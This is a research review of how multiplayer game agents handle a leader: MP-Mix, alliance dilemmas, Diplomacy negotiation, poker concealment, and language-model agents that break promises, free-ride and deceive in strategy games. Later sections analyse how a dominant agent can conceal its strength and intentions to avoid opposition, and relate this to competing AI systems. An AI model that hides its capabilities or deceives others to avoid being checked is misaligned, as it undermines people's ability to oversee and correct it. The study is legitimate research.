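With MaxN, player 1 expects a score of 5, 3 or 6 from the three branches, and chooses c. With Paranoid search, it expects 5, 3 or 2, and chooses a. If it uses the offensive strategy against player 3, it looks only at player 3's score, which would be 2, 2 or 0, and chooses c.

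In this tree, attacking player 3 is also player 1's best move, so MaxN and the offensive strategy agree. They would choose different branches if the first position on branch c were (4, 6, 0). MaxN would choose a, where player 1 gets 5, but the offensive strategy would still choose c. Compared with branch a, player 1 would lose one point, player 3 would lose two, and player 2 would gain three, even though player 1 made the sacrifice.

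### Deciding when to defend and when to attack

MP-Mix, the program that Zuckerman and colleagues built, switches between these methods during a game. Before each of its moves, it goes through the following steps:

1. Estimate every player's current score.
2. Subtract the second-highest score from the highest. The result is the leader's margin.
3. If MP-Mix itself is the leader and the margin is at least T_d, the defensive threshold, use Paranoid search.
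4. If another player is the leader and the margin is at least T_o, the offensive threshold, use the offensive strategy against that player.
5. Otherwise, use MaxN.

The third step assumes that a clear leader should expect attacks, so the Paranoid assumption is roughly true for that player. With very high thresholds, the program always plays MaxN. It attacks whenever someone else is leading if T_o is zero.

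The margin is the gap between first and second place, whatever MP-Mix's own rank. If two players are far ahead of MP-Mix but close to each other, it attacks neither. Zuckerman and colleagues reason that the two front-runners will weaken each other while the players behind them catch up. MP-Mix thus has a simple form of strategic restraint built in, but its programmers did the reasoning about how other players would respond.

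### Results in Hearts and Risk

The first test was Hearts, a four-player card game in which players try to avoid taking penalty cards. Each heart adds one point to a player's score, and the queen of spades adds 13. A tournament runs over several deals until someone reaches 100 points, and the player with the lowest total wins. Trailing players can make the leader take penalty cards. They can also take penalty points themselves to keep the last-place player below 100, so that the tournament doesn't end while the leader is still ahead.

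In the most informative experiment, three players always used MaxN while the fourth player's strategy varied. Each version of MP-Mix played 500 tournaments, and any threshold it used was set to 20.

| Fourth player | When it is well ahead | When another player is well ahead | Tournaments won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full MP-Mix | Defends | Attacks the leader | Over 32% |
| Defensive-only MP-Mix | Defends | Maximises its own score | 28% |
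| MaxN | Maximises its own score | Maximises its own score | About 23% |
| Paranoid | Defends | Defends | Just over 20% |
| Offensive-only MP-Mix | Maximises its own score | Attacks the leader | 16% |

A MaxN player facing three others like itself should win 25% of the time, so the 23% gives a rough idea of the noise. The offensive-only version's poor result is far outside that noise, but the benefit of adding attacks to a player that already defends is much less certain. If attacks made no difference, a four-point gap between the full and defensive-only versions would still arise about one time in six.

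Zuckerman and colleagues say the offensive-only version failed because it weakened its own position to hold back the leader, while the other two players moved closer to winning. This free-rider problem was severe here because none of the three MaxN players would ever help stop the leader. But the explanation is incomplete, since the full version weakened itself in the same way and still came first. Perhaps stopping a leader is worthwhile only for a player that can protect the lead if it gains it.

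Defending seems to help even when no opponent has a rule for attacking the leader. In an earlier experiment with 800 tournaments per version, the opponents were two Paranoid players and one MaxN player. With a defensive threshold of 25 and no attacks, MP-Mix won 6 percentage points more often than the best opponent. When a MaxN player took MP-Mix's seat, it won 5 points less often than the best opponent. All the programs searched to the same depth, so Paranoid search's ability to look further ahead can't explain the gain.

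Risk offers far more moves than a program can search, so Zuckerman and colleagues had their programs consider only the three most promising plans of conquest each turn. They first ran games with two players of each type and no attacks on the leader. At the best defensive threshold, the MP-Mix pair won 43% of 750 games, compared with 30% for the Paranoid pair, 27% for the MaxN pair, and an equal share of 33%.

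A second set of 750 games pitted one full MP-Mix player against a MaxN player, a Paranoid player and three ready-made computer opponents. MP-Mix won 27% of the games, compared with an equal share of about 17%, and the hardest ready-made opponent came second with 20%. These games included no defensive-only version of MP-Mix for comparison, so it's unclear how much the attacks contributed.

*The MP-MIX algorithm* (Zuckerman and Felner, 2011) later added the board game Quoridor and reported that MP-Mix significantly outperformed both older methods in various settings in all three games.

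### How much players can hurt each other

To explain why MP-Mix gained more in Risk than in Hearts, Zuckerman and colleagues proposed a measure called opponent impact. They call a position influential if the player to move has some action that lowers a particular opponent's estimated score. Opponent impact is the share of all positions that are influential:

opponent impact = influential positions / all positions

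In Bingo it is zero, because nobody can affect anyone else's card. In Go Fish it is one, because players can always ask each other for cards. It can also change within a game. In backgammon it falls to zero once the two sides' pieces have passed each other.

Hearts and Risk have too many positions to count, so the researchers sampled positions from 100 tournaments at each search depth. They counted a position as influential if the available moves led to at least two different scores for some opponent. With a search depth of one move, 4% of positions in Hearts and 83% in Risk were influential. With deeper search, the share in Hearts rose but stayed below 40%, while the share in Risk reached about 89%.

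The ranking fits the results, but two games are too few to establish the link. The measure also counts only whether a player can affect an opponent, not how much damage the player does or how much the attacker loses by attacking. In the modified game tree above, whether attacking player 3 makes sense depends on those two amounts.

### Whether it emerges without a rule

Zuckerman and colleagues wrote MP-Mix's rule for dealing with leaders, chose its thresholds and tuned the Hearts scoring by hand. MP-Mix therefore doesn't show whether an agent would develop leader-targeting on its own.

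MP-Mix needs a separate rule for attacking the leader because its estimates measure a player's position, such as its cards or territory. Cohen-Solal points out that maximising one's own score is not necessarily the best way to finish above one's opponents. If the estimates were each player's true chance of winning, a MaxN player would attack the leader whenever doing so raised its own chance, without an extra rule. Self-play can teach an agent to estimate these chances, so a reward for winning might be enough to produce an agent that attacks the leader.

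To find out whether agents attack the player who is ahead, we need a record of who attacked whom. The average scores of trained Diplomacy agents such as DORA and Diplodocus don't show this. *Catan*, a trading and building game, would be a good game to study because its "robber" piece lets a player block a rival's income and steal a resource. But *Agents of Change* (Belle, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) tested its language-model *Catan* agents only in two-player games, where there is just one opponent to rob.

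In Duffy and colleagues' study of language models playing full-press Diplomacy, each player labels every other player after a round of negotiation, from enemy (−2) to ally (+2). The labels a player receives typically get worse as its army grows. At first sight, this looks like the beginning of a coalition against the leader.

However, most of the change comes from the player that is growing. As it gains supply centres, it increasingly labels everyone else an enemy, while the others' labels for it stay closer to neutral. This looks more like the defensive half of MP-Mix than the offensive half. The growing player could also simply be pursuing its goal, since each model's prompt set a target of 18 centres and a large power must take the remaining ones from other players.

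OpenAI's o3 is a partial exception. Other players rated it more warmly than they rated the average model with an army of the same size, but their ratings may still have changed as its army grew. Those players were all copies of Devstral-Small, so the result reflects the opinions of one small model.

Neighbours may also become less friendly toward a growing power because of its threats rather than its lead. Duffy and colleagues found that models' messages became more aggressive as the models gained units. In three of the four models examined, more aggressive messages were closely associated with worse relationships.

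Attitudes also predict attacks poorly. Another language model judged whether four of the models kept their promises, and found that they broke between 35% and 51% of them in the next set of orders. They broke promises to their immediate neighbours especially often, which suggests that nearness matters a good deal when they choose whom to attack.

*Multi-Agent Step Race Benchmark*, by a developer who publishes as lechmazur, uses a simpler game that comes closer to measuring actions. Three players race to a finish line between 16 and 24 steps away. They talk in public, then each secretly picks 1, 3 or 5 steps. Players who pick the same number don't move, so anyone can block the leader by guessing its number, but the blocker doesn't move either.

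Some models say they are making this sacrifice. GPT-4.5 told a rival, "I'm sacrificing my chance to ensure P3 doesn't win." Others accept losing if they can still place well. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, announced a move of 5 to secure second place. But lechmazur chose these quotations because they were entertaining, and players in this game often lie about their moves.

One scripted player in the same race, Silent Greedy, never speaks and always picks 5. It needs only four or five successful moves to win, and a single rival can stop it on any turn by also picking 5. It still won 42% of its 725 games, counting shared wins as fractions, compared with an equal share of 33%. Its opponents, most of them language models, must often have failed to block it even though its moves were predictable.

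Another script, Silent Blocker, tries to match the finishing move of a leader who is within five steps of the goal. It won 31% of its games, compared with 33% for a similar script without a blocking rule. The difference is well within the uncertainty of their ratings, so blocking gave no clear advantage.

In elimination games, players can vote against the leader. lechmazur's *Elimination Game Benchmark* had eight models from early 2025 or earlier vote each other out. In one published excerpt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet abandoned its closest ally, calling it "too strategically strong to face in the final rounds". This is an explicit example of targeting the leader, but it is a single hand-picked case.

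In Murphy's *Agent Island*, by contrast, GPT-5.5 won 68 of its 152 games, or 45%. With seven players per game, chance alone would have given it about 22 wins. It could not have won so often if its rivals had reliably identified the strongest player and voted it out.

GPT-5.5's rivals may not have known whom to target, though. The names were hidden, so they could not single it out for its reputation, and the game has no territory or running score to show who is ahead. GPT-5.5 may also have been good at seeming harmless, or at winning over the eliminated players, who choose the winner. Its record is therefore consistent with rivals trying to remove the strongest player and often picking the wrong one.

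## Why the trailing players may fail to unite

Stopping a leader helps every trailing player, but only the attacker spends troops or turns and risks revenge. Each of them would therefore prefer that somebody else attack. Economists study this tension in public-goods games. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) notes that individuals in these games can benefit from a shared return while contributing too little to it, which is known as free-riding. Free-riding by other players hurt Zuckerman and colleagues' attack-only Hearts program, which won 16% of its tournaments.

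Suppose a leader has a 70% chance of winning and two trailing players have 15% each. An attack by either one takes 20 percentage points from the leader, which the trailing players share equally. It also weakens the attacker, which loses 12 points to the other trailing player. These invented numbers give each trailing player the following chances:

| Own choice | If the other attacks | If the other holds back |
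|---|---|---|
| Attack | 35% | 13% |
| Hold back | 37% | 15% |

Each trailing player does better by holding back, whatever the other does. If both hold back, each stays at a 15% chance of winning, although a joint attack would have more than doubled it.

The attack leaves the attacker worse off because it uses up 12 points and the attacker's share of the leader's loss is only 10. That share shrinks as the number of players grows, so extra rivals don't necessarily make a leader less secure. With six trailing players, as in Diplomacy, an equal split would give each only 3.3 points, and even an attack that used few points could leave the attacker worse off.

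In this example, attacking would lower the player's chances even if nobody reacted, so holding back isn't strategic restraint. It can be when one attack is enough to stop the leader. Suppose a lone attack would raise the attacker's chance of winning from 15% to 20% and the bystander's to 40%, while a second attack would add little. Either player would attack if it were sure the other wouldn't, but each would rather the other did. Waiting for that reason is strategic restraint, and if both wait, nobody stops the leader.

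### A formal definition

Hughes and colleagues define the problem for zero-sum games in which each player has two possible actions. In a three-player game, they fix the third player's policy, which leaves a two-player game with four payoffs:

- R is what each player gets if both cooperate.
- S is what a player gets for cooperating while the other defects.
- T is what a player gets for defecting while the other cooperates.
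- P is what each player gets if both defect.

The remaining game is a social dilemma if it meets three conditions:

1. R > P, so both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection.
2. R > S, so a cooperator wants its partner to cooperate too.
3. T > R or P > S. In the first case, greed tempts a player to exploit a cooperative partner. In the second, fear of exploitation makes it defect.

The dilemma is strict if 2R > T + S also holds, which means that two players do better by cooperating steadily than by taking turns exploiting each other. An alliance dilemma is a social dilemma between two players of a larger zero-sum game, where both can gain only because the third player loses.

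### Matching and Odd One Out

Two small games illustrate greed and fear separately. In both, three players each choose one of two actions, and they split a prize of 1 equally if all three choose the same action. In Matching, if one player chooses differently, the other two get 1/2 each and that player gets nothing. In Odd One Out, the player who chooses differently takes the whole prize.

Now suppose one player is stubborn and always chooses the same action. The other two face these payoffs:

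| Game | Cooperating means | R | S | T | P | Source of the dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Differing from the stubborn player | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 | Fear (strict) |
| Odd One Out | Matching the stubborn player | 1/3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Greed (not strict) |

In Matching, two allies can shut out the stubborn player and earn 1/2 each, but an ally who is the only one to differ from the stubborn player gets nothing. If the partner cooperates with probability c, cooperating earns c/2 on average, while copying the stubborn player earns c/2 + (1 − c)/3. Copying is therefore better unless the partner is certain to cooperate. Hughes and colleagues simulated two independent learners, each of which gradually shifted towards the action that earned it more. Unless both started out certain to cooperate, they ended up copying the stubborn player and earning 1/3 each.

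In Odd One Out, the stubborn player wins everything if both of the others differ from it. Suppose each of them matches it with probability m. Both match with probability m² and share 2/3, and exactly one matches with probability 2m(1 − m), in which case the other takes the whole prize. Their joint return is

(2/3)m² + 2m(1 − m)

Each player's average payoff is highest at m = 3/4, where it is 3/8. They could raise it to 1/2 by taking turns being the odd one out, but that requires coordination.

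The trailing players learn to match less often, because a player whose partner matches with probability m earns m/3 by matching and m by differing. Both therefore drift towards never matching and earning nothing. Small differences in starting point or learning speed can change the outcome. If one player stops matching early, the other earns nothing whatever it does, so it no longer has a reason to change.

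The stubborn player profits in both games without any skill. Because the others fail to ally, it gets 1/3 of the prize instead of nothing in Matching, and the whole prize instead of 1/3 in Odd One Out.

To see how common such dilemmas are, Hughes and colleagues generated 1,000 symmetric three-player games in which each player chose one of two actions. A player who chose differently from both others received a payoff set by that action, a random number between 0 and 1, and the other two split the rest equally. For each game, they tried 11 policies for the stubborn player, from never choosing a given action to always choosing it. In 54% of the games, at least one policy produced an alliance dilemma, and 12% had a strict one. Dilemmas were more common when the stubborn player was more predictable.

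A calculation from the payoff table gives nearly the same figure. If the stubborn player always chooses the same action, a dilemma exists whenever the two random numbers are both above 1/3 or both below it, which happens in 5/9 of the possible games. Alliance dilemmas therefore don't depend on finely tuned payoffs, at least in games this simple. We can't infer from this sample how often they occur in Risk or Diplomacy, where the leader also responds to its rivals.

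### Contracts between learning agents

Hughes and colleagues next built a toy market called Gifting. Three players each start with five chips of their own colour. On its turn, a player must either give one of its own chips to another player or discard it. When these chips run out, the player with the most chips from others wins, and tied winners share a prize of 1. If everyone always discards, all three tie at zero and get 1/3 each. Two players who exchanged chips would beat the third and get 1/2 each, but each would do better by accepting a chip and giving nothing back.

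Agents trained independently by reinforcement learning stopped giving chips and ended up with the three-way draw. When the researchers replaced one agent with a script that copied another agent's moves, the copied agent learned to give chips, and the pair shared the prize. The agents could therefore learn to exchange chips when a partner reliably reciprocated, but they did not form such a partnership on their own.

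The proposed remedy is a peer-to-peer contract. At each step, every agent may name a partner and an action for each of them. If two agents submit the same contract, they must carry it out. Two agents with this ability consistently shut out a third that lacked it. When all three could sign contracts, they competed for partners, signed more contracts as training went on and discarded fewer chips.

In another version, agents could break a contract but lost a point of reward if they hadn't fulfilled it within six steps. This version was harder to learn because agents act almost randomly early in training and break most of their contracts, so they learn that signing is bad. The researchers had to push agents into random contracts during training until they discovered that keeping one could be worthwhile. The agents then formed alliances, though they gave fewer chips than under binding contracts.

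In both versions, an outside authority enforces the deals. Players trying to stop a leader in Risk or Diplomacy don't have one.

*Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) proposes risk aversion as a remedy that needs no enforcement. In two-player collaborative games, ordinary agents tended to learn to free-ride. Sufficiently risk-averse players avoid this because a free-rider does badly if its partner stops trying. But risk aversion could make players less likely to cooperate against a third player. In Matching, the safe choice is to copy the stubborn player, which guarantees at least 1/3, while cooperating may earn nothing.

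### Promises and punishment in Diplomacy

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game*, studied agreements in full-scale Diplomacy. They let agents that DeepMind had trained on human games, and then by reinforcement learning, negotiate in fixed formats. Two agents could agree not to attack each other for a turn, or on exactly what all their units would do. An agent chose a deal by simulating the next turn with and without it and looking for terms that benefited both sides.

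Negotiators that could make binding agreements on exact moves won up to 2.49 times as often as otherwise identical agents that could not communicate. Peace agreements raised the win rate by up to 56%. The advantage grew with the number of negotiators.

The researchers then made the agreements non-binding and introduced agents that could break them. One type, the Conditional Deviator, assumed its partner would keep the deal and chose whatever move was best for itself. It won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their word. The temptation to break a deal in an alliance dilemma also appears in this game, which has seven players and an enormous number of possible moves.

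Kramár and colleagues tested two defences. Some agents refused to negotiate with a player for the rest of the game once it had broken a deal with them. Others, called Sanctioning Agents, also tried to hurt it. They chose moves to maximise

V(own) − αV(deviator)

where V is a player's estimated chance of winning and α is the weight on punishment, which the researchers set to 1. Refusing to negotiate greatly reduced the deviators' advantage or removed it. Punishment worked better, and deviators won less often than Sanctioning Agents when the punishers were in the majority.

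The team also tuned a deviator to beat six Sanctioning Agents. It broke a deal only when the immediate gain was large and the other players were too weak to retaliate effectively. The best version kept 99.8% of its peace agreements and won only 1.7% more often than its opponents. Punishment thus made almost all agreements reliable, except for a few late in the game, when it no longer deterred the deviator.

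However, the researchers programmed the agents to punish, and punishment is a shared good. A Sanctioning Agent gives up some of its own chance of winning to deter deviators, which benefits everyone, so each agent would do better if the others did the punishing. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of Sanctioning Agents is only close to an equilibrium, because agents may gain by not punishing when it would hurt their own chances. They suggest that repeated games against the same opponents, or reputations, might be needed to keep cooperation stable. Their experiments compared types of agent and did not record whether alliances formed against the leader.

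### Whether negotiating in words helps

Language models can explain a common danger, propose a plan and assign each player a part in it, but a promise helps only if others believe it. *Dynamic Coalition Structure Detection in Natural Language-based Interactions* (Kulkarni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) scores agreements by multiplying an agreement's value to a player by how likely that player thinks its partner is to honour it. These scores distinguished agreements that Diplomacy players were likely to keep from those they were likely to break.

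In Duffy and colleagues' Diplomacy games, language models most often broke the promises that a coalition needs. The four models examined broke 60% to 78% of their promises to attack together and 66% to 76% of their promises to support another player's units. They broke only 10% to 30% of their promises to stay neutral. Those promises are easy to keep because they may require no action, but staying neutral doesn't stop a leader.

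These figures overstate deliberate betrayal because the language model that judged the promises counted any failure to act as a breach. Players in these games often gave invalid orders, so some models may have tried to help and failed. Each model's figures also come from only eight games. Still, an ally who needs support suffers just as much when the failure is accidental. *DPBench* (2026) found that language models have difficulty coordinating when they must act simultaneously, so even willing allies may struggle to act together.

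Agreements were more reliable in the Risk-like game that O'Neill and colleagues designed. Language models kept about 70% of them, compared with 65% for human players, a difference that could be due to chance. Negotiation was valuable, but an agent prompted to deceive when necessary kept only 62% of its agreements, and its win rate rose from 22.2% to 32.7%. The models' relative honesty therefore doesn't show that they had escaped the dilemma, since they could have won more often by deceiving. Training or prompting that rewarded winning might remove that honesty. Players also often wouldn't have known whom to unite against, because objectives and distant territory were hidden.

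In the three-player race by lechmazur, everyone can see who is leading, but a player who blocks the leader gives up its own move, while the third player can still advance. Models argue about who should do the blocking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote, "I'm not being your personal bodyguard anymore while you free-ride to victory." Gemini 2.5 Pro told a rival, "You are just as responsible for stopping the leader as I am." The silent script that always picks 5 is an example of Hughes and colleagues' stubborn player, and its opponents could have held it back by taking turns blocking it.

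Language models do sometimes unite against a leader. In Every's *AI Diplomacy*, a public contest from the same project as Duffy and colleagues' study, OpenAI's o3 organised a "stop Germany coalition" when Gemini 2.5 Pro, playing Germany, seemed close to winning. o3 then won, according to a summary on ElevenReader. Firstpost describes a game in which o3 persuaded Claude to abandon its alliance with Gemini by raising the prospect of a four-way draw, then eliminated Claude and won. These are selected highlights, but they suggest that a player will do the work of organising a coalition, despite the free-rider problem, if it expects to take the leader's place.

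Better reasoning does not guarantee cooperation either. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) describes a public-goods game in which players could choose between a group that allowed punishment and one that didn't. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, cooperated at first but shifted toward the group without punishment. By the sixth round, its stated reason was that it could "maximize my personal gains through free-riding without facing penalties".

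Huynh and colleagues found that more recent models often contribute by habit in a shared-pool game, but a group that relies on such habits is fragile. In groups that mixed different models, a single player who stopped contributing in the last round often made the group miss a target it would otherwise have reached. Groups that had contributed more than necessary could still reach the target.

Whether or not the group succeeds, a player who pays less expects to finish with more than a groupmate who pays more, except when failure is certain to wipe out everyone's savings. When Huynh and colleagues modelled agents copying whichever type earned more, the least generous model spread in a population consisting of a single six-player group, and the group succeeded less often. In a population of 30, whose members played in many randomly mixed groups, the model that paid exactly its share did best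 at moderate and high risk. A contest with one winner resembles the single group because each player needs to finish ahead of the others at the table. After players stop a leader together, the one who contributed least may be in front.

### What this means for a dominant agent

A common interest in stopping a dominant agent is not enough to make its rivals keep it in check, although people sometimes expect them to, including in debates about competing AI systems. Rivals do so most reliably when attacking leaves the attacker itself better off, because it gives up little, there are few others to share the benefit, or it hopes to win. If the attacker hopes to win, the coalition may simply replace one dominant agent with another, as o3's did.

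When a player would lose more than it gains by attacking the leader, the trailing players need a way to make their promises credible. The clearest successes came in games whose designers enforced contracts or programmed agents to punish. Agents that can negotiate but can't enforce their deals may still cooperate out of habit or training. But the leader is in little danger if that cooperation breaks down when an attack would bring heavy losses.

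Enforceable deals don't necessarily favour weaker players. In Gifting, two agents used them to shut out a third that was no stronger than they were, and a leader could similarly offer one rival a deal to stay neutral. Often the leader wouldn't need to offer anything, because each trailing player already does better by holding back, as with the 70% leader described above.

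## Concealing strength and intentions

Trailing players can unite against a leader only if they know who the leader is and consider it dangerous. A strong player can therefore avoid opposition through threat concealment, which means making oneself look weaker or less hostile than one is.

A player can keep the truth from its rivals in several ways:

- It can keep information private. A poker player who doesn't show its cards has said nothing false.
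- It can mislead by action, making the move that a weaker or friendlier player would make. It might pass up a bet with the best hand, or keep its army away from a border it plans to cross.
- It can lie, for instance by telling a neighbour that it doesn't want the neighbour's territory.

Misleading by action is the closest of these to strategic restraint because the player usually gives something up to do it, such as a bet or a head start. Staying silent or lying often requires no immediate sacrifice, although a lie may make others trust the player less later.

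Players also hide strength for different reasons. A poker player hides a strong hand to keep an opponent betting who would otherwise fold, and so wins more. A leader in Risk hides its strength to avoid provoking several rivals, who might attack it together or in turn. Only the leader's motive is threat concealment, although both players may behave in much the same way.

### Hiding a strong card from one opponent

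Kuhn poker, which Harold Kuhn introduced in 1950, is simple enough to show the poker player's motive exactly. The two-player version uses only a Jack, a Queen and a King. Each player puts one chip into the pot and receives one card. The first player either bets another chip or checks, which means passing without a bet. After a check, the second player has the same choice. A player who faces a bet can call by matching it, or fold and lose the first chip. If both players check, or if one calls the other's bet, the higher card wins the pot.

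The first player has infinitely many equilibrium strategies. They differ only in α, a probability that it can set anywhere between 0 and 1/3.

| Card | First player's strategy | Second player's strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | Bets with probability α, otherwise checks and folds to a bet | After a check, bets with probability 1/3; never calls |
| Queen | Always checks, then calls a bet with probability α + 1/3 | After a check, checks; calls a bet with probability 1/3 |
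| King | Bets with probability 3α, otherwise checks and calls a bet | Always bets or calls |

If α is 1/3, the first player always bets its King. If α is 0, it never bluffs with a Jack and always checks its King, as if the card were weak. Both ways of playing the King earn the same number of chips on average:

| Move with a King | Against a Jack | Against a Queen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet | 1 | 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1 = 4/3 | 7/6 |
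| Check | 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1 = 4/3 | 1 | 7/6 |

A bet wins an extra chip when a Queen calls, and a check wins an extra chip when a Jack bluffs. With a Jack, the first player loses 1 chip on average, and with a Queen it loses 1/3, again whatever α is. Its expected result per hand is therefore

(−1 − 1/3 + 7/6) / 3 = −1/18

for every α from 0 to 1/3. An agent could hide its best card every time or never hide it, and do equally well. Concealment can thus follow from calculation, with no third player to fear and no instruction to deceive. How often an agent conceals a strong card is also a poor measure of its cunning.

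Checking the King isn't quite strategic restraint, because a bet would earn no more if the second player kept calling as often as before. But betting can be worse than checking if the opponent adapts. If a player who never bluffs started betting its Kings, an observant opponent would fold every Queen, and the player would win only 1 chip with a King instead of 7/6.

### Pluribus and six-player poker

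The same problem arises in full-scale poker, where everyone soon folds to a player that bets only with the best possible hand. Brown and Sandholm explain in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* how Pluribus, their 2019 program for six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, avoided this. Before acting, it worked out what it would do with every hand it might hold in that position. It balanced its actions across those hands so that a bet revealed little about which one it held, then made the move for its actual hand.

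Pluribus trained by self-play, using no human games, for eight days on a 64-core server, at a cost of about $144 at the cloud computing prices of the time. The training produced a rough plan for the whole game, called the blueprint, which treated similar hands as identical and included only a few bet sizes.

Pluribus generally followed the blueprint in the first of the four betting rounds and searched for a better strategy in the later ones. The search allowed each player to continue in any of four styles: the blueprint, or a version of it that leaned towards folding, calling or raising. An opponent could punish a predictable strategy by switching styles, so the search favoured a balanced one.

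Brown and Sandholm tested the program against professionals who had each won more than $1 million at poker. They measured results in thousandths of a big blind, the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand.

| Match | Hands | Pluribus's average gain per hand | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Pluribus against five professionals | 10,000 | 48 | 25 | 0.028 |
| Five copies of Pluribus against one professional | 10,000 | 32 | 15 | 0.014 |

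Thirteen professionals took turns in the first match, and two played 5,000 hands each in the second. The gains include a statistical correction for luck. Brown and Sandholm consider 48 a very high win rate at this level, though each result is only about two standard errors above zero.

The evidence that Pluribus was strong comes from these matches, because its training method, counterfactual regret minimization, is proven to approach an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games but not in games with more players.

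Pluribus hid its cards from five opponents at once, but they had little reason to unite against it, because poker players don't profit from stopping a leader and these players didn't know one another's scores during the matches. When five copies of Pluribus played one human, the copies couldn't deliberately gang up on the human, because Pluribus had no information about who its opponents were and never adapted to them.

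Pluribus often opened a betting round with a bet after only calling in the round before, which many players consider a mistake. It could have been betting a strong hand it had concealed or bluffing with a weak one, and the habit alone doesn't show which.

### Multiplayer poker since Pluribus

In Texas hold'em, most players usually fold early, leaving two for much of the hand. Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Reasoning* that it is therefore unclear how well programs like Pluribus handle contests in which everyone stays involved. They used self-play to train an agent, Solly, for Liar's Poker, in which nobody drops out.

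Each player in Liar's Poker holds hidden digits, and players take turns bidding on how many of one digit all the hands contain in total. The next player must raise the bid or challenge it. If everyone challenges, the bidder may change its bid once, which is called a rebid. The final bidder collects one unit from each opponent if its bid was right and pays each of them one unit if it was wrong.

A rebid can conceal strength. A player with several 3s can bid on 2s first, see how the others respond, and then switch to 3s. A rebid can also rescue a player with a weak hand from a losing bid. In a small three-player version, Solly, which learned through self-play, rebid in about 33% of hands, compared with about 8% for each of its expert human opponents. These rates don't show how often Solly was hiding strength rather than escaping a losing bid. Solly won 54 of 100 hands against two experts at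 a time and gained 0.17 units per hand, with a standard error of 0.15, so it may have been no better than they were.

Language models have also begun to play poker well, at least against one opponent. *SpinGPT* (2025) reported that even frontier models could not play competently from prompts alone. By May 2026, *PokerSkill* (2026) had given a language model written rules of strategy, with no extra training and no program to calculate the moves. In two-player hold'em, the model performed within the range of systems built on such programs. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) and the poker contest in *Game Arena* (2026) also involve only two players, so they can't show how models deal with several rivals.

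Tests with more players mostly compare language models with one another. In Vals AI's *Poker Agent*, 17 frontier models played 20,000 hands at a ten-seat table. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* describes a contest among nine models, most of which struggled with bluffing. In *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, by Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues, models wrote poker programs that competed at six-player tables. The better models tended to write balanced or aggressive programs, while the weaker models wrote more defensive ones. None of these contests shows whether a general-purpose model could beat professionals at a six-player table, as Pluribus did.

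Frontier models also play very differently. In the tournaments of *Poker Arena* (2026), Gemini chose to put money into 14.8% of pots and GPT into 32.0%. Grok bet or raised more than three times for every call, whereas Kimi called more often than it bet or raised. Claude finished with the most chips. Kimi's many calls could have hidden strong hands, but they could just as well reflect a passive reluctance to bet.

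### Hiding strength from several opponents

A leading player who fears a coalition can hide its strength, perhaps by leaving some territory unclaimed. This makes an attack less likely, but it also lowers the player's chance of winning if nobody attacks.

| Leader's choice | Chance that rivals attack | Chance of winning after an attack | Chance of winning without one | Overall chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
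| Show strength | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.40 |
| Hide strength | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.52 |

Hiding is better here, and it would stay better as long as the chance of an attack on a hidden leader was below 0.5. Hiding is also strategic restraint, since the leader gives up a gain because of how it expects its rivals to react. If rivals attacked with probability 0.2 whatever they saw, the leader would win 60% of the time by showing its strength and only 52% by hiding it.

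The benefit of hiding depends heavily on the number of rivals. Suppose the leader has three, each of whom decides independently whether to attack, and one attack does as much harm as several. The chances in the table then imply that each rival attacks an open leader with probability 0.26 and a hidden one with probability 0.07. If the leader faced only one such rival, it would win 56.8% of the time by showing its strength and 57.1% by hiding it. Hiding therefore raises the leader's chance of winning by 12 percentage points against three rivals but hardly at all against one. This difference would be smaller if rivals held back in the hope that somebody else would attack.

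Hiding strength may stop working if rivals learn to distrust apparent weakness. Suppose one player in four is strong, and weak players always look weak. If a fifth of strong players hide their strength, a player who looks weak has about a 6% chance of being strong. If all strong players hide it, the chance rises to 25%, the same as for a player rivals know nothing about, so looking weak no longer reassures them. Hiding might still be worthwhile, though, because rivals would be certain that a player who showed its strength was strong.

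The objection is more serious when hiding leaves a trace. Experienced players of multiplayer *Magic: The Gathering*, a card game in which players build up their forces over several turns, report that they distrust anyone who has played nothing substantial by the fifth turn. A weak player would usually have played something by then, while a player who has done nothing may be saving cards for a sudden win. If a quarter of players were strong, and 30% of strong players and 5% of weak ones behaved this way, two out of three players who did so would be strong. These players find it safest to look mediocre, since both obvious strength and obvious weakness attract attacks. Their account is anecdotal, but it shows why a player pretending to be weak has to act as weak players actually do.

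### Secret objectives in Cooperate to Compete

Players in the Risk-like game by O'Neill and colleagues have a clear reason to hide their intentions, because objectives are secret and deals aren't binding. To measure deception, the researchers gave another language model, GPT-5.2, each negotiation and the private reasons an agent had recorded for its messages, and had it look for lies, deliberately misleading statements and intentions hidden in bad faith.

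The reference agents, drawn from six Google, OpenAI and xAI models, behaved deceptively in 20.2% of their negotiations without being prompted to. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the best players, was deceptive in 31.2%. In one game, a player called Yellow hid from Blue that their objectives conflicted, allied with both Blue and Green, and then talked Blue into attacking Green. When Blue later betrayed it, Yellow pretended to forgive Blue, renewed the alliance and used Blue's support before turning on Blue and winning.

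Agents won more often when O'Neill and colleagues prompted them to use deception "when necessary", but two other prompts worked nearly as well:

| Prompt | Negotiations with deception | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| No extra guidance | 21.1% | 22.2% |
| Use deception when necessary | 83.0% | 32.7% |
| Propose deals that favour yourself | 30.3% | 30.9% |
| Ask for more troops from others | 22.9% | 30.9% |

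Each row covers 162 games, so the differences among the last three win rates could easily be due to chance. Deception helped, but agents could apparently gain about as much by asking for more.

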